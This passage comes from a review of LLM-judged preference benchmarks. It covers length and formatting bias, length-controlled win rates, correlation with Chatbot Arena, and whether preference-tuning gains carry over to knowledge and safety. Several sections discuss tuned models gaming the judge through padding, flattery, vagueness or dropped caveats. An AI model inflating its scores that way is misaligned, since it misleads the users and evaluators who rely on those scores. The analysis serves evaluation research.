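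The correction also cuts the DNO model's lead over GPT-4-0613 from almost 19 percentage points to about three. GPT-4-0613's answers were very short, averaging 1,140 characters. Its corrected score puts it 146 rating points behind GPT-4 Turbo, which is half the gap implied by its raw score but still more than twice the gap in Chatbot Arena. Length therefore explains much, but not all, of why the judge rates this model lower than Arena voters do.

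### How much of the gain from preference tuning is length

The leaderboard compares finished models, so it can't show how much of a model's length came from tuning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured answer length before and after using PPO to tune 7B Llama models on three kinds of preference data. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions with human labels, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange with users' upvotes as labels, and from 59 to 94 in dialogues with synthetic labels.

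To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they grouped answers by length in 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. Gains among answers of similar length made up only 2% of the total gain on the general questions, compared with 27% on the dialogues and 53% on the technical questions, where the starting model's answers were already near the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then threw away the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length L:

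reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

| Data | Standard PPO | PPO with the length reward | Longest of eight untuned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogues | 63% | 64% | 52% |

These are win rates against the starting model, as estimated by a panel of LLM judges. A reward based only on length did about as well as one trained on preferences, but longer text alone doesn't explain why. On the general questions and the dialogues, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than training on the length reward, yet scored worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

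Shorter answers could also win. For the technical questions, Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that the longer answer was preferred in half of the pairs. The resulting model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before tuning, and beat the standard PPO model 57% of the time. But the same balancing made the dialogue model worse, so it doesn't work reliably.

The best estimate for DPO comes from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length instead of adjusting the score afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five baseline answers to every AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline answer from the same band. Hu and colleagues ran the Tülu 2 models, with and without DPO, on both AlpacaEval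 and AdapAlpaca.

| Tülu 2 model | AlpacaEval 2, before → after DPO | AdapAlpaca, before → after DPO | Gain in rating points, AlpacaEval 2 and AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% | 154 and 82 |
| 13B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% | 170 and 95 |
| 70B | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 148 and 100 |

At matched length, 68% to 84% of the gain from DPO remains when measured in percentage points. This slightly overstates what remains, because the models start from higher win rates on AdapAlpaca, where a given improvement adds more points. On the rating scale, 53% to 67% remains. Length therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2.

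The matching is rough, and the error could be in either direction. DPO lengthened the 70B model's answers from 184 to 267 words on average, while the baseline answers averaged 146 words in the shortest band and 355 in the next. An answer that grew from 190 to 210 words would be compared with a much longer baseline answer than before, while one that grew from 210 to 390 would be compared with the same one as before.

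The remaining 100 points are probably still too many for the 70B model, because voters rated WizardLM-70B, which was trained only by imitation, just nine points below it.

### Can a model still raise its corrected score by changing length?

Length can still change the AlpacaEval score after the correction, though by less than before. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits, then varied the limits on the AlpacaEval prompts. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, a difference equivalent to 54 rating points. The original Llama model scored 22.9%. At the best length, the trained 8B model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a much stronger commercial model.

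Hu and colleagues' banded answers provide another test, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote all of them and only the permitted length changed.

| Average words per answer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Between 146 and 708 words, the correction shrinks the range of win rates from 50 points to about 10. At 913 words, the raw win rate drops by four points, but the corrected one drops by 18. This is probably because almost every answer in this band is far longer than the baseline's, which averages 364 words. The length term is then nearly the same for every prompt, so the regression has little information to separate it from the model term. The same problem could affect any model whose answers are consistently much longer or shorter than the baseline's.

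The choice of correction can also change which model ranks higher. "Pinned and Still Unstable" compared two corrections. One kept only prompts where the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other, and the other was a logistic adjustment like AlpacaEval's. Three judges' surprising preference for Qwen3-Next-80B over the larger Qwen3-235B held up under both. But a Claude Haiku judge preferred Gemini Flash-Lite to Gemini Flash on the length-matched prompts, and Gemini Flash under the logistic adjustment.

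*WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real users' conversations, has a simpler rule. If its judge rates an answer only slightly better than its rival, and that answer is more than K characters longer, the win becomes a tie. Answers rated much better keep their wins regardless of length. Visitors to the leaderboard can choose K. The rule made very little difference on this benchmark, since even the best setting, a K of 500, raised the correlation with Arena ratings only from 0.973 to 0.976. WildBench also gives its judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, which may already focus the judging on content.

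Researchers still correct for length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a way to control length during reinforcement learning and reports Arena-Hard scores with and without the benchmark's own length adjustment. On the hard prompts, the adjustment lowered its method's score from 20.40% to 17.30%, which is 0.37 points above the closest rival's 16.93%. That lead is smaller than the one-point difference Yorke saw when rerunning the same judge on unchanged answers.

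### When a longer answer is a better answer

An answer that covers another case or explains a missing step needs more words, so a score that removes the effect of length also removes some of the credit for those additions. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate, and Dubois and colleagues list the wish to compare answers at equal length as one of their simplifying assumptions.

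People tend to prefer longer answers. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, when one answer was clearly longer than the other, crowd workers chose the longer one 64% of the time, and the GPT-4 judge in version 1 did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time, only seven percentage points less than that judge.

Hu and colleagues had 25 people from the tech industry compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers with the AlpacaEval baseline. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for a detailed, relevant and logical response.

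| GPT-4 Turbo's answers | People | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was much closer to people's choices in all three cases, and the results for Llama 3 70B were similar. People reacted slightly more strongly than the judge did to the difference between concise and detailed answers. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that LLM judges favor long answers while people aren't swayed by length.

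Hu and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable. The length-controlled win rate estimates a preference between answers of equal length, not how people will judge the answers as written. When people compared the same three sets of answers with AdapAlpaca's baseline answers, which are similar in length, the sets won 29.6%, 56.0% and 58.9% of comparisons. The corrected scores are closer to these figures than to people's choices in the table, though the gap for the enhanced answers is still more than nine points. On AdapAlpaca, the GPT-4 judge's win rates were within 1.2 points of people's for all three sets, so matching lengths beforehand worked better here than correcting afterwards. But the correction did raise the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings of models from 0.94 to 0.98.

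These findings can both be true. When a strong model follows an instruction to give more detail, the extra words usually add information, and people like the result. But on the leaderboard in early 2024, some of the longest answers came from small, heavily preference-tuned models, so length was a poor guide to quality. The correction may therefore rank different models well but unfairly lower the score of a model that has become more thorough.

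Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information. They found that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, preferred an original answer to the same answer pasted three times, and that answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost.

"Following Length Constraints in Instructions" argues that many prompts have no right length to correct towards. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and on what device. The paper's version of AlpacaEval therefore states a word limit in each prompt, set by the shortest answer from three strong models, and any answer over the limit automatically loses. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49.3% of cases and won 29.2% of contests, while Llama 3 70B Instruct exceeded it in 10.2% and won 38.5%. Padding can't help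 a model on this test, but the score now depends heavily on how well the model counts words, which few users ask a chat assistant to do.

### What a length correction leaves in

Length is the only feature of style that AlpacaEval's correction adjusts for. Lists and bold type make answers longer, so the correction may remove a little of their effect, but it doesn't adjust for any preference a judge has for formatted answers over plain ones of the same length.

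Formatting may now matter more than length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five newer judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing Markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o only 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

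The same judges differed in their length bias. When one answer was a longer but no better version of the other, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer one, at 0.44 and 0.40. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, though it warns against extending this result to other prompts and instructions. A length correction estimated with one judge should therefore not be applied to another.

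Preference tuning can amplify a feature that the length correction doesn't adjust for. In a deliberately artificial experiment, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran DPO on a small Llama model, using pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model went from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading, although no training answer had more than three.

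In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and had three people judge 100 pairs for each feature. LLM judges chose the version that flattered the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. LLM judges also favored vague answers, with many general claims and few specific ones, much more than people did.

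Confident phrasing also raises scores. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even though correctness should have decided the verdict. A model that learned to drop its caveats could raise its score without making its answers longer or more accurate.

Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression could include terms for other features, such as lists. This is practical for features a program can count. Measuring flattery or vagueness would require another model, which would have its own biases. Each added term could also remove real quality along with the style, as the length term can.

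Some errors in AlpacaEval's rankings have little to do with style. With length control, an 8B Llama 3 model tuned with SimPO scores 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.4% for Llama 3 70B Instruct. WildBench ranks the 70B model higher, even with its own length rule switched off. WildBench attributes the difference to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its instructions to the judge. More than half of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for information. The 8B model does about as well as the 70B model on those prompts but is clearly weaker on coding and mathematics.

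## Does a high correlation with Chatbot Arena make a benchmark trustworthy?

Researchers, including Rosset and colleagues, have often defended benchmarks that use an AI judge by pointing out that they rank models much as Chatbot Arena does. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a paper on a newer tuning method, makes this argument for Arena-Hard. For AlpacaEval, the reported rank correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.98.

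### Where the 0.98 comes from

The number is a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the same models in two lists. If d is the difference between a model's places in the two lists and n is the number of models, then, with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where Σd² is the sum of d² over all the models. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Dubois and colleagues chose this measure because win rates and Arena ratings don't rise together in a straight line. The drawback is that it ignores the size of every gap. A benchmark that exaggerated each difference between models tenfold would still have a perfect correlation if it kept them in the right order.

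Dubois and colleagues compared the 38 models that had both an AlpacaEval score and an Arena rating in early 2024. The raw win rate correlated with the ratings at 0.94 and the length-controlled win rate at 0.98. By the formula, the typical disagreement about a model's rank fell from nearly four places to about two. Some of that improvement may be luck. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Dubois and colleagues had also tried other corrections for length, which reached 0.95 and 0.96, and picking the best of several results tends to overstate it slightly.

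The choice of models matters more. More than two-thirds of the 120-plus entries on AlpacaEval's leaderboard at the time played no part in the calculation. A heavily tuned model that was not on Chatbot Arena could rank near the top of AlpacaEval without lowering the correlation.

### How the figure has held up

In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) repeated the comparison with 23 models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash down to Tülu 2 DPO 70B. They used Chatbot Arena's rankings of 18 April 2025, mainly the style-controlled version. They also included IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program scores without a judge.

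The last column of the table covers only the 16 models that voters ranked highest and is calculated from the scores that Liu, Liu and Cohan list.

| Benchmark | 23 models, style-controlled ranks | 23 models, ordinary ranks | Top 16 models, style-controlled ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.761 | 0.839 | 0.37 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 | 0.30 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.74 |
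| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.893 | 0.76 |

Dubois and colleagues used ordinary ratings, so the fair comparison is a fall in correlation from 0.98 to 0.815. Length control also no longer improves the correlation. The length-controlled score does slightly worse than the raw one in every column, though with 23 models a difference that small could easily be chance.

Some of the individual errors are large. Gemma-2-9B has a length-controlled win rate of 44.9% on AlpacaEval, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is 45 times its size, has 39.2%. That difference puts Gemma about 41 points ahead on the rating scale, but Arena voters ranked Gemma 74th and the Llama model 22nd. Gemini 1.5 Flash has AlpacaEval's top score, 57.0%, but voters ranked it 41st. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46.5%, and voters ranked it 18th.

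These errors tend to be similar within model families. Among the 23 models, AlpacaEval ranked none of the six Llama models higher than voters did, and none of the seven Gemma and Qwen models lower. Random noise would rarely produce that pattern. It would arise easily if the models in each family shared a style that the judge and the voters weigh differently, but we can't tell from the table whether the judge's or the voters' preferences are more unusual.

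Liu, Liu and Cohan found that all the benchmarks of this kind had lower correlations than when they were released. They think this is likely because the models they tested were stronger and so harder to rank. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because Arena-Hard and IFEval ranked the same models much better than AlpacaEval did.

A narrower range of quality would also lower a correlation, since models of similar quality are harder to rank correctly. The widest gap in the voters' ranking is between the top 16 models, ranked 10th to 74th, and the bottom seven, ranked 92nd to 119th. AlpacaEval scores all of the top 16 above all of the bottom seven. Its correlation drops to 0.30 within the top group and about 0.11 within the bottom group. Nearly all of the overall correlation of 0.746 therefore comes from distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

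Two results count against another possible explanation, that AlpacaEval's judge, a GPT-4 Turbo release from November 2023, is too old to rank assistants that have overtaken it. Arena-Hard's first version uses the same judge by default, and its correlation held up far better. When Liu, Liu and Cohan gave Arena-Hard's prompts to the newer GPT-4o and asked only for a verdict, without reasoning, the correlation was 0.911, almost the same as before.

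That leaves the prompts as the most likely main cause. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the prompts, the judge and the form of the verdict separately. Arena-Hard's prompts gave a higher correlation with Chatbot Arena than AlpacaEval's in every comparison where only the prompts changed. This isn't very surprising, because Arena-Hard's prompts came from Chatbot Arena's visitors and are mostly hard technical questions, on which strong models differ more.

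### Other models, other correlations

The correlation also depends heavily on which models are compared. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a benchmark in which one language model writes the questions, two others debate them, and a committee of models picks the winner. The paper compared this benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena to those of older benchmarks, first on nine models and then on 15.

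| Benchmark | 9 models | 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Auto-Arena | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Adding six models cut Arena-Hard's correlation almost in half, yet Liu, Liu and Cohan later measured a correlation of 0.905 on a different set of 23. With so few models, misplacing one can lower the correlation a lot. If nine models are in perfect order and one of them moves three places, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.90, so the differences between the older benchmarks in the nine-model column mean very little.

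Auto-Arena's own 0.92 correlation with Chatbot Arena may not have lasted. *LivingArena* (2026) ran Auto-Arena's procedure on ten recent models and compared the ranking with that of a new benchmark in which models write questions to expose each other's weaknesses. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.018. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in Auto-Arena and seventh in the new benchmark, while GPT-5.5 came fifth in Auto-Arena and first in the new benchmark. The comparison included no human votes, so it can't show which ranking is better, but two uncorrelated rankings can't both be close to Chatbot Arena's.

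Arena-Hard's second version also looks weaker on newer models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's 750 prompts on 22 models and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's scores from September 2025. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation on the same data, so the two can't be compared directly. With the open model DeepSeek-V3 as judge, tau averaged 0.48, which means the judge and the voters agreed on about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On Liu, Liu and Cohan's 23 models, the first version of Arena-Hard agreed with voters on 88% of pairs and length-controlled AlpacaEval on 77%.

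Don-Yehiya and colleagues set out to study the choice of baseline and found that it matters. With o3 as the baseline, tau fell to 0.32, and with the mid-ranked Qwen3 32B it rose to 0.58. o3 was the strongest model in the set and beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and prompts on which every rival loses don't help rank the rivals. But a good baseline can raise tau only so far. When DeepSeek-V3 compared every model with every other, with no fixed baseline, tau was still only 0.495. The best of the five judges, gpt-oss-120b, reached 0.514. All five were open models, so a stronger commercial judge might do better.

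### Why one tuned model can escape notice

All these correlations are calculated across a group of models, most of which were not tuned to the benchmark in question. They are therefore weak evidence for the claims in preference-tuning papers, which concern a single model, often one trained to give responses that an LLM judge prefers.

Suppose AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena put 38 models in exactly the same order. One developer then tunes a model towards the judge, and it climbs seven places on AlpacaEval but none in the votes. Its d is 7, and each of the seven models it passed drops one place, so Σd² = 49 + 7 = 56. The correlation is

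1 − (6 × 56) / (38 × 1,443) = 0.994.

Among ten models, the same jump gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 336/990 = 0.66. On a longer leaderboard, the error matters just as much to anyone evaluating the tuned model, but it lowers the correlation less.

A benchmark could rank one of the 38 models 13 places too high, a third of the leaderboard, and still have the published correlation of 0.98 if it put the others in the right order. Even if it moved the worst model to first place, the correlation would be 0.85, which is higher than AlpacaEval's actual correlation on the newer models. The constant reply that scored 86.5% would rise by roughly that much.

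A judge with a strong style bias can still agree closely with people when the models it scores differ little in style. The invented judge from earlier gives style a weight of 0.8, where voters give it 0.1. Suppose that across a group of models quality has a standard deviation of 1, style has one of only 0.2, and the two are unrelated. The ordinary correlation between the judge's scores and the voters' is then 0.99. If one team adds a full unit of style to its model and changes nothing else, the judge's score for that model rises by the equivalent of 139 rating points and the voters' by 17.

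The same arithmetic shows why similar models are hard to rank. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks from 1 to 0.1 while the judge and everything else stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.69. Gao, Liu and colleagues found a similar drop in real data. When they counted only pairs of models with close Arena ratings, leaving out pairs whose margins of error overlapped, the agreement between benchmarks and voters fell sharply.

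A test can even correlate well with votes without measuring what voters see. IFEval has the highest correlation of any single benchmark in Liu, Liu and Cohan's comparison, but it tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, which is only part of what people like in an assistant. Their own benchmark, AlignEval, tests the model as a judge and uses none of its own answers. The model chooses between other models' answers in 2,671 pairs, and its score is how often its choices match those of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.856 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 with Claude's, both above AlpacaEval's. Presumably this works because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Training can change that, and Liu, Liu and Cohan acknowledge that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval rank by training it as a judge, without really improving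 its answers.

### Nine versions of one model

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) test more directly how benchmarks behave on tuned versions of the same model. They took one supervised version of Llama 3.1 8B and ran DPO on it nine times, with three learning rates and three values of β. They then ranked the nine results on four tests, all judged by the open model Qwen3-Next-80B: length-controlled AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, and a simulated Arena rating in which the judge replaces the voters.

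Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the simulated rating correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval's correlations with them were −0.28, −0.42 and −0.17 respectively. A team that chose its settings by AlpacaEval would have tended to pick versions that scored low on the other three.

The reversal did not appear on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, where AlpacaEval's correlations with the other tests ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. Nine versions, each trained once, is also a small sample. And since no people voted, AlpacaEval may have been right about the 8B model. Mahadik and colleagues suspect that its judge is more sensitive to small changes because it outputs a single token and gives no reasons, but they did not test this. Still, benchmarks that have each correlated well with Chatbot Arena across different developers' models can disagree completely about the settings for one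 model.

### What the benchmarks can still rank

Judged benchmark scores are still informative for models from independent developers, who have tuned to different data and mostly not to the test. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. All three judges ranked the models in the same order despite some bias toward their own answers, because the differences between the models were larger than the bias. Preference tuning also doesn't always spoil the ranking. Among the 23 models in Liu, Liu and Cohan's study, voters ranked Tülu 2 DPO 70B last, and length-controlled AlpacaEval ranked it second to last.

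Combining tests also helps. When Liu, Liu and Cohan averaged each model's rank on length-controlled AlpacaEval with its rank on IFEval, the correlation with Arena votes rose from 0.746 to 0.925. Combining Arena-Hard with IFEval in the same way raised it from 0.905 to 0.946. A model tuned to score well with an LLM judge would gain on only one half of the average, though a team that knew about the average could train for both.

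How far to trust a benchmark's ranking of two models depends mostly on how far apart they are in strength. Liu, Liu and Cohan's table has 16 stronger models and seven weaker ones. Length-controlled AlpacaEval correctly orders all 112 pairs that combine a stronger model with a weaker one. Of the 139 untied pairs within the same group, it correctly orders 81, or 58%, which is not much better than chance. A model before and after preference tuning will usually be in the same group.

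## Do gains on judged benchmarks carry over to knowledge, reasoning and safety?

Many papers on preference tuning rely mainly on LLM judges, yet some of their abstracts claim better reasoning, more accurate answers or less harm. Researchers can check such claims with tests that have right answers, where a pleasant tone doesn't raise the score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) combined many of these tests into SOS-Bench and compared the results with Arena-Hard scores.

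### What SOS-Bench measures

SOS-Bench pools 19 existing benchmarks with 152,380 questions and reports three scores. The world knowledge score covers about 22,600 questions on academic subjects, mathematics, coding and reasoning. The instruction following score covers only 740 prompts, most of them from IFEval. The safety score covers about 129,000 questions on topics such as toxic language, social stereotypes and attempts to talk a model into harmful answers.

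The published margins of error are consistent with a score that weights every question equally, which gives the largest tests the most influence. One test of stereotypes supplies 45% of the safety questions. Another safety test covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so it gives credit for wrong answers. A less capable model can therefore look safer.

Feuer and colleagues use the three scores as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They concede that honesty involves more than knowledge, but argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it.

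They also compared eight leading models on existing leaderboards. Arena-Hard scores correlated with Chatbot Arena ratings at 0.81, but with LiveBench at only 0.51 and HELM at only 0.40. LiveBench and HELM are collections of tests with right answers. Chatbot Arena ratings correlated with LiveBench at 0.65 and with HELM at 0.68, so human votes also reflect a good deal besides accuracy. Human votes may reflect accuracy better than the judge's scores do, but eight models are too few to be sure.

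### Supervised tuning and preference tuning compared

Most of the tuning experiments start from Llama 3 8B. With supervised tuning, more data brought higher scores for knowledge, instruction following and safety, and dataset size predicted these scores better than how the data was selected. Arena-Hard was the exception. Varied prompts also seemed to help. A model trained on 800,000 coding examples scored 9.3% on coding, while one trained on 4 million mixed examples scored 18.6%, though the difference in dataset size may explain some of that gain.

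Feuer and colleagues then ran DPO with UltraFeedback on three models trained on different supervised data. The arrows join each model's scores before and after DPO.

| Supervised data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mixture | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
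| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Arena-Hard gains for the Tülu and Magpie models are each equivalent to about 200 rating points. World knowledge fell slightly in all three models. Changes in instruction following were smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Only the Magpie model became clearly safer. The choice of supervised data made more difference than DPO. Before DPO, the models were already up to 7.2 points apart on instruction following and 6.7 on safety.

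The comparison between the Magpie and Tülu models counts most against Arena-Hard. The Magpie model scored 40.8% on Arena-Hard after DPO, while the Tülu model scored 4.3% with supervised tuning alone. But the Tülu model had the higher score for knowledge, instruction following and safety.

The UltraChat row is less certain than the other two because the paper reports different results for the same model elsewhere. There, the model starts at 4.4% on Arena-Hard, and DPO lowers its safety score to 46.8 instead of raising it to 48.5. In that second set of results, all five preference-tuning methods tested raised the Arena-Hard score, but none improved knowledge, instruction following and safety together. IPO, a variant of DPO, had the highest Arena-Hard score but the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. ORPO, which needs no separate reference model, slightly improved knowledge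 and instruction following but lowered safety by almost five points.

These experiments used one preference dataset and small models, and Feuer and colleagues left larger models to future work. The results show that a big gain on judged benchmarks can come with almost no gain in skill, but they don't rule out that preference tuning can teach skills.

### How the judge weighs correctness and style

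To find out what drives the judge's verdicts, Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions and gave them to four judge models. Each judge had to compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. On average, an evaluated model's overall score correlated at 0.999 with its style score, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

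Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly give style the most weight, but the correlations are weak evidence for this. A judge that favours an answer may mark it up on every criterion, as people often do. In 12,000 verdicts from GPT-4o, the marks for correctness, completeness and style largely rose and fell together. The instructions also define style as varied wording and creativity, with penalties for long lists and stock introductions, so a high style mark does not show a preference for formatting. Safety may matter little here because most models received nearly identical safety marks.

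In a second experiment, the researchers altered the Magpie model's post-DPO answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Drop in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

This is better evidence, because only the answers changed. A judge that takes off 13% for a serious error in every answer is a poor guide to accuracy. But the four changes differ greatly in extent, since sarcasm affects every sentence, while a wrong fact leaves the rest of a long answer intact. In the published example, the error is one piece of advice about formatting data in a long plan for building a chatbot. Shortening the answers also removed tips and code comments that some users would want. No people judged the altered answers, so the experiment can't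 show that voters would have been stricter, and Chatbot Arena's voters also miss factual errors.

Not every superficial change raises a model's score. When the researchers padded another model's answers with real references, some only loosely relevant, its score fell by almost half.

### Fourteen preference datasets and two algorithms

Before SOS-Bench appeared, Ivison, Wang and colleagues compared judged scores with other tests under controlled conditions in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They ran DPO on the 13B supervised version of Tülu 2 with each of 14 preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, stayed within one point of the starting model's 55.4% with every dataset.

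Training on UltraFeedback gave the best overall result. It raised the instruction-following average from 44.2 to 52.8 and truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3, while reasoning rose by three points and coding by less than one. The two large gains depend partly on model judges, because the instruction-following average includes both versions of AlpacaEval and trained classifiers decided which answers were truthful.

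Using human votes instead of the LLM's labels did not solve the problem. DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena raised the instruction-following average by more than six points, but the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with votes released in 2023 and to 58.1 with a 2024 set. Ivison and colleagues infer that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers.

With the same data, PPO did slightly better than DPO, by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. PPO helped most with coding and safety, but it lowered truthfulness. AlpacaEval and mathematics scores can also diverge depending on the choice of reward model. Both reward models in the table have 70 billion parameters.

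| Data for the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 26.7% | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| Six datasets combined | 31.6% | 51.5% | 61.8 |

The effect was clearer still when Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for three passes through the prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but its IFEval score peaked about halfway through the first pass and its GSM8K score at the end of that pass, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model had a similar effect. AlpacaEval scores were highest with the weakest penalty, where mathematics scores had dropped. The likely reason is again that GPT-4 both labelled the preference data and judged the AlpacaEval responses.

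AlpacaEval's length correction did not reveal the problem. Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, said in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that these PPO models had high length-controlled scores but were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". He called them a good example of why people should not trust AlpacaEval blindly.

Alibaba's Qwen team described the same trade-off in a note on its early models, which Lambert quotes. DPO improved the models' results in human preference evaluations but worsened their benchmark results. The note gives no figures for either effect. According to Lambert, developers saw this trade-off repeatedly in early experiments.

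### When the preference data target skills

More recent results show that the trade-off depends heavily on the data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with five public datasets on the same supervised models, with fixed training settings. They evaluated the resulting models on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

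| Preference data | MMLU | MATH | IFEval | HumanEval (coding) | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 12.1 | 72.5 | 57.9 | 50.1 |
| TuluDPO | 63.5 | 22.7 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5 | 18.8 | 71.6 | 61.6 | 51.4 |
| HelpSteer | 62.0 | 14.9 | 73.9 | 59.2 | 50.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 60.0 | 15.1 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 50.2 |

TuluDPO, the preference data for Tülu 3, also gave the best average score on a Qwen model. Like UltraFeedback, it uses LLM-judged pairs, so an LLM's labels don't prevent a model from gaining skills. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. Requests for information make up 49% of UltraFeedback but 38% of TuluDPO, which has a substantial share of mathematics and coding prompts. Narrow targeting has risks, though. The code-only dataset gave the Llama model its best coding score but cut its score on a test of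 school science from 55.0% to 45.1%. The Qwen model had no such loss.

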